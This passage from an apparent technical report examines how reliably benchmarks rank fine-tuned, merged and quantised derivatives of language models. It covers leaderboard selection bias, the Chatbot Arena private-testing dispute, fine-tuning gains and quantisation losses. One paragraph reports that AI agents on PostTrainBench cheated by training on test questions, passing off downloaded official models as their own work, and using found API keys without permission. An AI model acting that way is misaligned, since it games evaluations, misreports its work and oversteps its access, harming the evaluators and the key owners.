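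Yang and Chen later analysed 395 models from the first version, comparing each with the one ranked just below it. Of the 394 differences, 391 were not statistically significant, even before correcting for selection, and the typical difference was 0.17 standard errors. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which would be convincing if its developer had tested only one model. Under the correlations Yang and Chen considered most relevant, the lead would remain significant if the developer had picked the winner from at most 13 to 17 variants, but not from 27. No one outside the developer knows how many variants it tested. The leaderboard could separate strong models from weak ones, but a derivative's exact rank, including first place, meant very little.

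### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Yang and Chen took the number 27 from a dispute about a different leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Its visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model's answer will win. A lead of 17 points, for instance, means winning about 52% of votes.

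*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google tested 10. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

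To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

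LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the normal margin of error. That is correct. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, and two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who publishes the higher score exploits this ordinary noise. With a standard error of 11, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

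Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. In its own simulation, which used identical models and real data from the site, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, explains that the bias grows only slowly with the number of versions and shrinks as votes accumulate. The bias eventually disappears because the winner keeps receiving new votes that played no part in its selection.

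The note also argues that a developer who tests several versions may find one that really is better, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers do this. Versions do differ in ability, so the 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models may partly reflect a real difference. LMArena's figure of 11 points is therefore a better estimate of how much luck alone adds to a well-tested model's score, because the larger figures also include real improvement. Willison, however, criticised LMArena's first public reply for ignoring the incentive that the policy creates. A company that can hide its failures has a good reason to tune many versions to voters' tastes.

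In Meta's case, the public could not download the listed version. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. LMArena added the downloadable version to the site separately. Selection can therefore inflate official scores too. A derivative might look worse than an official release only because the official score belongs to an unreleased, specially tuned version.

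Singh and colleagues also argued that private tests give companies more Chatbot Arena data to train on. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data. When they increased its share of a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on Chatbot Arena. The result is better evidence that training on the same kind of task raises a score, as with multiple-choice questions and word problems.

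### Testing the winner again

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure its lead on another. Noise in the first set doesn't bias the final estimate, which uses only the second set. If the winner was lucky on the first set, its lead will shrink or disappear on the second.

Kahana and colleagues needed more than five million answers to score 2,026 models. Retesting the 24 winning entries and the four official versions on another 1,000 questions each would take 28,000 answers, or about half a per cent as many. For mathematics, GSM8K's test set would be suitable because it has 1,319 questions and the original comparison probably used training questions. If the Qwen2.5-7B winner and the official version disagreed on 10% of them, the standard error of the gain would be 0.9 points, small enough to detect a true gain of 2.4 points.

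The second set loses its value if people keep using it to choose models. An evaluator who retests five finalists and reports the best result introduces a new, smaller selection effect. LMArena has adopted a version of this remedy for Chatbot Arena. It said if a developer tests more than ten models in parallel before a release, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

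### Shrinking the scores

When no unused questions are available, an evaluator can correct the winner's score by moving it towards the average of its group. The size of the correction depends on how much of the spread between models is real. If V is the variance of their true abilities and e² is the variance due to luck, then

corrected score = group average + V/(V + e²) × (score − group average)

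Suppose 30 mathematics fine-tunes average 88%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the best scores 91%. The total variance is 1.5², or 2.25. If luck accounts for a standard deviation of 1.0 point, its variance is 1.0, which leaves 1.25 for real differences between the models. Real differences therefore make up 1.25/2.25, or 0.56, of the variance. Multiplying the best model's 3-point lead over the average by this fraction gives a corrected score of 88 + 0.56 × 3, or 89.7%. If the official version also scored 89.7%, the best model's apparent lead of 1.3 points over it would disappear.

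This method works best when the models' abilities follow a bell curve. It will over-correct the score of one exceptional model in an otherwise ordinary group. The correction also depends on which group is used. Derivatives in the Kahana trees scored on average more than ten points below the official version, and their scores varied so widely that shrinking them towards the average of a whole tree would hardly change them. A group of models with the same declared purpose would work better, as long as the evaluator chooses it without looking at the scores.

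### Publishing every attempt

If a developer reports all the scores of every version it tested, readers can correct for the selection themselves. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

If the number of attempts is unknown, a reader can still estimate how many would make a lead unconvincing. A simple, cautious method is to divide 0.05 by the probability that a single comparison between equal models would produce a lead at least that large. For example, the software-repair fine-tune of Qwen3.5-4B led its parent by 3.2 standard errors. That probability is about 0.0006, so the result would still be convincing if the developer had picked the best of about 80 versions.

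Yang and Chen use a more precise form of this calculation that accounts for how similar the versions are. They recommend that leaderboards ask developers how many versions they tested and whether they chose those versions before seeing any scores. The second question matters because the calculation assumes a fixed list of candidates and does not cover someone who looks at the ranking, merges the current leaders and submits the result, as many Open LLM Leaderboard users did. For models made that way, even a complete list of attempts is not enough, so the evaluator has to test them on new questions.

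## Fine-tuned versions: measured gains and losses

Several fine-tunes published in 2026 for agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, score 15 to 25 points above their parent models. Gains that large are unlikely to be luck. Other fine-tunes for agent work score below their parents. How much a fine-tune gains depends a good deal on the training method and on how the evaluator ran the parent.

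### Learning from examples and learning from rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked examples. For a prompt x and an example answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the software adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The training loss adds up one penalty per token, which is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore focuses on where the example differs from what the model would have written. The model can learn new behavior this way, but it can also learn behavior that does not suit it.

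Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses the model's own attempts. In a common method called GRPO, the model tries the same task several times and a program gives each attempt a reward r, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. The software then calculates

advantage of an attempt = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so this method needs a parent model that sometimes succeeds.

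Fine-tuning tends to change a model's token choices only slightly. In comparisons of mathematics models before and after fine-tuning, the preferred token differs at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the new choice is usually one that the original model already ranked near the top.

### Adapters for a particular harness

Each agent harness has its own tools and formats, and a model that has had little practice with them wastes steps on trial and error. To address this, Hugging Face trained three LoRA adapters for Qwen3.8-27B, one each for Pi, Hermes Agent and OpenCode, using reinforcement learning inside the corresponding harness (*Introducing harness adapters*, 2026). According to the announcement, as quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、Qwen3.8-27Bハーネス別LoRAアダプター公開* (2026), the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 39% to 55% with the Pi adapter.

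Local Model Watch's *「Qwen3.8-27B-pi-adapted」コード・端末操作特化LoRAアダプター* (2026) describes that adapter and reproduces figures from its Hugging Face page. Training mainly rewarded passing the task's own check, with a bonus weighted at 0.1 for using tools efficiently. The team planned 1,000 training steps, stopped after 191 and released the checkpoint from step 160. The team then gave the parent model and the adapter one attempt each at every task in Pi, at a temperature of 0.8 and with a limit of 100 steps.

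| Tasks, with thinking off | Number | Parent | Adapter | Only the adapter solved | Only the parent solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, hard tasks | 51 | 39.2% | 64.7% | 15 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86 | 39.5% | 55.8% | 16 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, without the tasks used to choose the checkpoint | 68 | 39.7% | 55.9% | 13 | 2 |

This report is better than those that come with most derivatives. It includes the paired results, and all three gains are statistically significant (p = 0.0023, 0.0013 and 0.0074). The team used 18 of the terminal tasks to pick the checkpoint, but the gain on the other 68 (last row) is practically the same, so this selection did not noticeably inflate the overall gain. The training tasks are also public, so anyone can search them for test questions.

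The SWE-bench Pro result rests on only 51 tasks, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported the rise to 64.7% but didn't mention the small number of tasks or, more importantly, that the parent model was run with thinking off.

Qwen3.8-27B can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, notes that the official version does so at the highest setting by default. The adapter's makers ran that comparison as well:

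| Model and setting | SWE-bench Pro, hard tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, thinking off | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| Parent, highest thinking | 64.7% | 54.2% |
| Adapter, thinking off | 64.7% | 56.6% |
| Adapter, highest thinking | 66.7% | 56.6% |

At its default setting, the official version ties with the adapter on SWE-bench Pro. The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with the parent solving 45 of 83 tasks and the adapter solving 47. A two-task difference is no evidence that the adapter is better.

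The adapter does save computation. On SWE-bench Pro, it used a median of 7,900 tokens per task, and the parent with thinking on used 34,400; on Terminal-Bench, the medians were 3,700 and 16,500. This is a large practical benefit on a home computer. When Willison asked the official version for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it used 22,276 tokens on reasoning and took 21 minutes. Local Model Watch also describes a software task on which the parent, with thinking off, repeated searches until it reached the 100-step limit. The adapter found the function, edited it, ran the tests and fixed the last failing case in eight tool calls. The training seems to have taught the model to work directly, which it could otherwise do only by reasoning at length.

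In December, *Harness Adapters for All, Now!* (Burtenshaw and Younes B, 2026) reported on adapters for another open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, in six harnesses. With the Pi adapter, the model solved 70.8% of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in at least one of three attempts, compared with 56.2% for the unmodified model, according to the passages in らぼまる's *Pi・Hermes Agent・Codex CLIアダプター、ローカル実行可能* (2026). These percentages equal 63 and 50 tasks respectively, a gain of about two standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. On the same tasks, the model with the adapter used 38% fewer output tokens and made 22% fewer tool calls.

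About 200 adapters made with these tools are now on the Hub, and outside developers have started to contribute their own. An adapter that helps in one harness may not help in another. *Why harness-native training* describes programming models trained separately in several harnesses and reports that each model does best in the harness it was trained in. Hugging Face's team also merged its three Qwen adapters into one for all three harnesses.

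Smaller projects seldom check their results this thoroughly. lorenzocazzador's *Coder (GRPO)* describes an adapter for Qwen3-8B that raised the score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 33 of 288 steps correct (11.46%) to 44 (15.28%), with p = 0.019. But lorenzocazzador introduces the released checkpoint as the one with the statistically significant gain, which suggests that others did not reach significance. If only three checkpoints were tested, a simple correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the gain would no longer be significant.

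### One hundred thousand agent transcripts

The harness adapters target one harness each, while *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to make a model better at agent work in general. The project, with members from Stanford, Berkeley and many other institutions, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 100,000 transcripts of other models carrying out tasks. The team chose the training data using three benchmarks of programming and terminal work, and did not use five other benchmarks until the choices were final.

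The table compares the researchers' model with its parent and two earlier fine-tunes of the same parent, DeepSWE-preview and Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal. DeepSWE-preview is the programming fine-tune whose lead over Qwen3-32B disappeared at temperature zero. The researchers ran each model in both a common harness and its original one and kept the better result.

| Benchmark | Parent | OpenThinkerAgent | Nemotron-Terminal | DeepSWE-preview |
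|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code), unseen | 28.9% | 32.4% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| BFCL-Parity (function calling), unseen | 68.3% | 85.9% | 69.1% | 77.2% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records), unseen | 6.8% | 47.8% | 62.6% | 8.7% |
| GAIA-127 (general research), unseen | 9.7% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 16.5% |
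| FinanceAgent-Terminal, unseen | 9.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 10.0% |
| Average | 22.8% | 44.8% | 40.9% | 26.7% |

"Unseen" applies only to OpenThinkerAgent and marks the benchmarks that did not guide its development. Its average gain over the parent model is 22.1 points on the five unseen benchmarks in the table and 21.8 on the two that guided development. If the team had only fitted its data to those two, the unseen gains should have been smaller. This is some of the best evidence that a fine-tune by outsiders can improve a model beyond its target benchmarks.

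The gains range from 3.5 points in code editing to 41 in medical records. The model probably did not learn much medicine to make the 41-point gain. Its parent most likely scored 6.8% because it could not work the tools, since Nemotron-Terminal, which Nvidia built for terminal work, scored even higher on the medical test. DeepSWE-preview, which was trained more narrowly, with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks, gained 13 points on SWE-bench Verified but scored slightly below its parent on Terminal-Bench and code editing.

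To decide what to train on, the team ran more than 100 smaller experiments. In each, it produced 10,000 transcripts a different way, fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-8B on them and scored the result. The source of the tasks made by far the largest difference. Of the 95 sources tested, SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic bug reports, gave the best software repair score, 32.3% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and the lowest-ranked source gave 0%. Questions from SuperUser, a help forum for computer users, gave only 13.3% on software repair but the best Terminal-Bench score, 10.9%.

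Mixing sources reduced this trade-off. Training on the top source alone gave 30.7% on software repair and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench, while a mixture of the top four gave 29.3% and 8.2%. Rewriting the tasks to make them harder or more precise did not reliably help, and the strongest models were not the best teachers.

The evidence for some of the smaller choices is weaker. Compared with choosing tasks at random, keeping those to which OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the longest answers raised the average over the three benchmarks by 3.3 points, and keeping those with the shortest answers raised it by 1.9. If answer length measures difficulty, as the researchers suppose, keeping the longest and keeping the shortest should not both help, so much of these differences may be noise.

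Others have reached similar scores by imitation. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 18,000 checked transcripts, and the resulting model solved 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The model's Hugging Face page gives no score for the parent. It also lists 58.8% when a separately trained checker chooses the best of sixteen attempts, but this figure should not be compared with a parent's single attempt.

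All these gains are relative to Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba released in 2025. Raoof and colleagues used it throughout so that their experiments would be comparable. By the time their paper appeared, Alibaba had published a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a reported 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, more than twice OpenThinkerAgent's score. The fine-tune improved on Qwen3-32B, but a user who wanted the best agent of about that size would have chosen the newer official release.

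### What imitation can transfer

A newer, better-tuned parent model is harder to improve. In June 2026 the developer Thomas Kim described an attempt to improve one, Qwen3.6-27B, in *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*. Kim fine-tuned the model on transcripts of stronger models solving tasks and tested the results on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The fine-tuning used QLoRA, which saves memory by storing the parent's frozen weights at four-bit precision while training an adapter on top of them.

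| Version | Pi harness | OpenHands harness |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 42.7% | 24.7% |
| First fine-tune | 28.1% | 34.8% |
| Second fine-tune | 40.4% | 23.6% |

Kim made separate fine-tunes for each harness, so each row of the table covers more than one model. In Pi, the unmodified model stayed ahead. The first Pi fine-tune was trained on about 1,600 transcripts, mostly from closed models and without the teachers' reasoning. It made faulty tool calls, got stuck in loops and lost 13 tasks out of 89. Kim suspects that some transcripts were badly exported. The second was trained on about 1,200 successful transcripts from open-weight models, with reasoning included, and came within two tasks of the unmodified model. It was better at breaking a task into steps and checking the result, but when it could not find a solution it kept exploring until time ran out. Its time limit was one hour and the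 unmodified model's was three, so the comparison could hide a small real gain.

In OpenHands, the first fine-tune solved nine more tasks than the unmodified parent model. Each was run once, with the parent stored at eight bits and the fine-tune at four. The difference is 1.5 unpaired standard errors, which is weak evidence of a gain. The parent's scores differ by 18 points between the two harnesses, so changing the harness made a bigger difference than any of the fine-tuning.

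Kim's result is compatible with the harness adapter results, despite the apparent contradiction. Kim ran the parent model with reasoning on, and Qwen3.8-27B also roughly matched its adapter when reasoning was on. No fine-tune in either case clearly solved more tasks than a recent official model at full effort.

Fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers can copy the stronger model's style better than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

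In the same study, imitation did improve performance when the training examples covered the skill being tested. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions, the largest LLaMA model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling those in the test, it scored 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better pretrained models than from more imitation data.

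Later work has qualified this conclusion. The teacher answers available in 2023 contained little reasoning, and a model trained only on conclusions has to learn to produce them without the intermediate steps. DeepSeek's distilled models and OpenThinker were trained on long written-out reasoning and improved in mathematics, and others confirmed these gains. Kim's two Pi fine-tunes also suggest that training on reasoning helps, although the teachers and the number of examples changed too.

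Keeping the examples close to what the student would do itself may also help. In Song's *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second agent with a specialised harness corrects the student's responses before the student's own, simpler harness carries them out. The student then trains on the corrected transcripts. With the simple harness, its average success rate across office work, tool use and science rose from 23.3% to 44.3%. Without this training, the same model reached 41.7% with the specialised harness. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model what the extra software contributed. A transcript from an unrelated teacher contains no such corrections, because the teacher never encounters the situations that the student's mistakes create.

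### Replacing the official instruction-tuned version

A fine-tune for general use is harder to make, because it has to match the official instruction-tuned version at everything from conversation to code. The best-documented attempt is Tülu 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 and published their data, code and results at each stage. They used supervised fine-tuning first, then training on preferences between competing answers, and finally reinforcement learning on mathematics and following exact instructions.

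| Test, models with 8 billion weights | Official instruction-tuned version | Tülu 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.2 | 68.2 | −3.0 |
| Facts about obscure subjects (PopQA) | 20.2 | 29.1 | +8.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 55.1 | 55.0 | −0.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench Hard) | 62.8 | 66.0 | +3.2 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 61.5 | 62.6 | +1.1 |
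| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.5 | 43.7 | +1.2 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 83.4 | 87.6 | +4.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 86.3 | 83.9 | −2.4 |
| Short programs, stricter tests (HumanEval+) | 82.9 | 79.2 | −3.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 80.6 | 82.4 | +1.8 |
| Conversation, judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.2 | 34.5 | +10.3 |
| Safety | 75.2 | 85.5 | +10.3 |
| Average | 62.2 | 64.8 | +2.6 |

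Tülu 3 beat a strong official release on average, which few derivatives of well-tuned models have done. More than nine tenths of its lead comes from three tests, which cover obscure facts, conversation scored by a judge, and safety. On the other nine tests, the two models' averages are within half a point of each other, and Tülu 3 does worse at programming. Which model is better depends on how much weight a user gives to each skill. The plain average weights all twelve tests equally, and two of them test programming.

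Supervised fine-tuning alone brought the average to 60.4, below the official version. Preference training raised it to 64.4, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.4 points. That short final stage used training questions from GSM8K and MATH and instructions like those in IFEval. It improved those three scores by 3.3, 1.7 and 1.3 points and left the others about the same.

The team also used only the twelve benchmarks above during development and kept a second set, including harder tests of knowledge, science and programming, unseen until the recipe was complete. To test how well models follow exact instructions, it wrote new types of constraint, because IFEval uses only 25, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Models from many developers did much worse on the new constraints than on IFEval's. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), by some of the same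 researchers, added 58 more and found that most models were closely fitted to IFEval's small set. A derivative's gain on IFEval alone may therefore be poor evidence of how well it follows a user's own instructions.

Tülu 3 took a professional team and a large amount of computing. PostTrainBench limits each fine-tune to ten hours on one GPU, which is closer to what an individual could afford, although AI agents do the work. By November 2026, the best agents had closed about 70% of the gap between the pretrained and the official instruction-tuned versions. But they trained a separate model for each test, and together these models still trailed the official versions by 12 points, so they are far from a general replacement.

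Agents have also cheated on the benchmark in several ways. Besides training on test questions, some downloaded an official instruction-tuned version and submitted it as their own. Others found keys to a paid model service and used them without permission to generate training data. A copy of the official version would get a high score even though the agent had done no fine-tuning. Comparing a derivative's weights with those of all related official releases would catch such copies, and the same check makes sense for uploads by people.

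### New ability or better reliability

Even an honest gain on a clean test leaves open what reinforcement learning has given the model. It may now solve problems that were beyond its parent, or it may only solve more consistently the problems that its parent solved now and then. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are correct, the standard estimate is

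pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two correct attempts out of eight, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

On a hypothetical ten-question test, suppose the parent model has a 20% chance of solving each question, while the fine-tune has a 90% chance on seven and no chance on the other three. With one attempt per question, the fine-tune scores 63% on average and the parent 20%. With 64 attempts per question, the parent almost certainly solves all ten at least once, while the fine-tune can't solve more than seven.

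*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with their parent models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with more attempts the parents caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the parent of a model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The parents also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model find good solutions more often but narrowed the range of problems it could solve. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, on a stronger teacher's reasoning, stayed ahead of its parent at every number of attempts.

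This fits how GRPO works, since its updates can reward only attempts that succeed. The main objection is that the parent models may have reached some correct answers by guessing. Answers in AIME, the American competition behind many of these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who picked at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of picking the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues read a sample of the parents' solutions to hard questions and found valid reasoning behind most of them, but the sample was small, so some doubt remains.

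Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. Under this rule, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B outscored the base model on recent AIME exams at every number of attempts they allowed. Some of the base model's success when many attempts were allowed had come from flawed reasoning that reached correct answers. However, a language model graded the reasoning, and it may have favored the trained model's tidier style.

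In another reply, *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argue that most such training is too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other areas. The trained model solved some puzzles that its parent had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the parent was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the parent was already strong, the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

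A controlled experiment makes the disagreement look smaller. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could do. On problems the model had already mastered, it mainly improved pass@1. The effect of reinforcement learning therefore probably depends on the model's pretraining and the problems used.

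Evidence on agent work is still sparse. *Why harness-native training* reports two measures for a programming model trained in OpenHands. The chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts rose by 4.7 points, and the chance of succeeding in all eight rose by 11.1. The share of failed commands from which the model recovered rose only slightly, from 63.9% to 66.8%. The training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, while adding a few it couldn't solve before. Inkling 2 Mini's adapter gained nearly 15 points with three attempts, but three is too few to tell whether the unmodified model would have caught up with more.

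The dispute matters less to someone who asks a model once and uses the answer, because going from 20% to 63% is an improvement for them whether or not the parent model could have produced the same solutions in 64 tries. It matters more to a programmer who can run tests on every attempt and keep one that passes. The programmer might do as well with the official release by spending more on computing, and could even get worse results from a derivative that no longer produces unusual approaches.

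A safety evaluator needs to know which account holds for the skill being tested. If reinforcement learning only makes existing ability more reliable, giving the official release several hundred attempts on the day it comes out shows roughly the most this kind of fine-tuning could later achieve. If long training on suitable problems adds new ability, as the logic puzzles suggest, that estimate would be too low. Distillation from a stronger model can exceed the estimate under either account.

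## Quantised, merged and directly edited versions

Developers can also change a model's weights without training it on anything new. Quantised copies, which make up a large share of many model trees, usually score about the same as the original or slightly lower. Some merges and direct edits score far higher than the model they started from, but much of the gain can disappear when they are compared with the best official version or setting.

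### Rounding four weights to four bits

Quantisation software divides a model's weights into small groups, often of 128, and stores each weight as a whole number on a scale that the group shares. With b bits per weight, there are 2ᵇ whole numbers to choose from, and the calculation is

step s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2ᵇ − 1)

stored number q = (w − smallest weight) / s, rounded to the nearest whole number

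restored weight = smallest weight + s × q

For example, a group of only four weights, 0.12, −0.40, 0.35 and −0.07, spans a range of 0.75. Four bits can represent the integers 0 to 15, so the step size is 0.75/15 = 0.05.

| Weight | Position on the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10.4 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.40 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 15 | 15 | 0.35 | 0 |
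| −0.07 | 6.6 | 7 | −0.05 | +0.02 |

The model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the results. If the incoming numbers are 1, 2, 1 and 3, the original weights give −0.54 and the restored ones give −0.50. A real model adds thousands of such products at a time, and many but not all of the errors cancel.

Each error is at most half a step, here 0.025. Removing a bit roughly doubles the step, to 0.107 with three bits. A single large weight also makes the step larger, because the whole group shares one scale. If the weight of 0.35 were 1.10, the step would be 0.10 for all four weights.

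GPTQ and AWQ are better methods than plain rounding. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the errors so far. AWQ rescales the weights that matter most for typical inputs, so that rounding affects them less. The choice of method can matter as much as the number of bits. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, used both methods to make four-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two copies scored within 0.3 points of each other on academic tests, but on conversation and programming tests the original averaged 53.7, the GPTQ copy 52.3 and the AWQ copy 49.4. Users therefore need a label that gives the method as well as the number of bits.

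### What rounding costs

Rounding only loses information, so the useful question is usually how much performance a copy loses. A copy that outscores its parent has most likely done so by chance. In the same study, an 8-bit copy of the 8B model scored 84.8% on GSM8K, and the original scored 82.8%. The researchers had tuned their quantisation settings on the group of tests that includes GSM8K, which made a chance lead more likely. On a second group of tests, which they kept for validation, the same copy led by only 0.4 points.

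Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models. The table shows their results for one of the two 8-bit formats they tested and for the 4-bit format. The first two score columns give average scores on the benchmarks of the old and new Open LLM Leaderboards, respectively. The new leaderboard rescales scores so that guessing earns zero.

| Llama 3.1 model | Bits | Old leaderboard tests | New leaderboard tests | Short programs (HumanEval) | Long inputs (RULER) |
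|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 | 74.1 | 27.6 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| 8B | 8 | 73.6 | 27.9 | 67.3 | 82.8 |
| 8B | 4 | 73.1 | 26.5 | 67.1 | 81.1 |
| 70B | 16 | 84.4 | 41.7 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| 70B | 8 | 84.2 | 41.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| 70B | 4 | 84.0 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| 405B | 16 | 86.8 | 48.7 | 86.8 | – |
| 405B | 8 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 87.0 | – |
| 405B | 4 | 86.8 | 48.2 | 85.1 | – |

In these carefully made copies, 8-bit quantisation barely lowered scores, and 4-bit quantisation lowered them by at most 1.7 points. An earlier study had reported a 10-point loss on the new leaderboard tests for the 405B model in the other 8-bit format, which stores whole numbers. Kurtić's team reduced that loss to 0.7 points with better settings.

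Quantisation can harm models that reason at length more than others, because a small error early in a long solution can spoil everything after it. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled into Qwen. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with quantised scores taken from whichever of GPTQ and AWQ did better.

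| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 47.4% | 38.1% |
| 7B | 63.3% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| 14B | 71.9% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 32B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% |

At four bits the losses are again small. At three bits they are large for the smallest model and moderate for the others. The losses are largest on hard tasks. The three-bit copy of the 7B model lost 1.1 points on GSM8K's school problems, 3.4 on MATH-500, 7.1 on programming and 9.2 on AIME's competition problems. The AIME loss is only 11 questions out of 120, but losses were generally larger on harder mathematics at other sizes too. An evaluator who tests a quantised copy only on easy questions may therefore miss most of the loss.

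Kurtić and colleagues tested the same distilled models with twenty answers per question. At four bits, the 32B model's score fell from 76.3% to 75.9% over three benchmarks, and the 1.5B model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.8%.

The kind of training may also matter. At three bits, QwQ-32B, an official Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on the AIME problems, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size lost about 10. Liu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning leaves a model more sensitive to small disturbances. One pair of models isn't enough to establish that, but it is a reason to compare a fine-tune with its parent at the precision people will use, since a lead at 16 bits might disappear at three or four.

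### A larger model in the same memory

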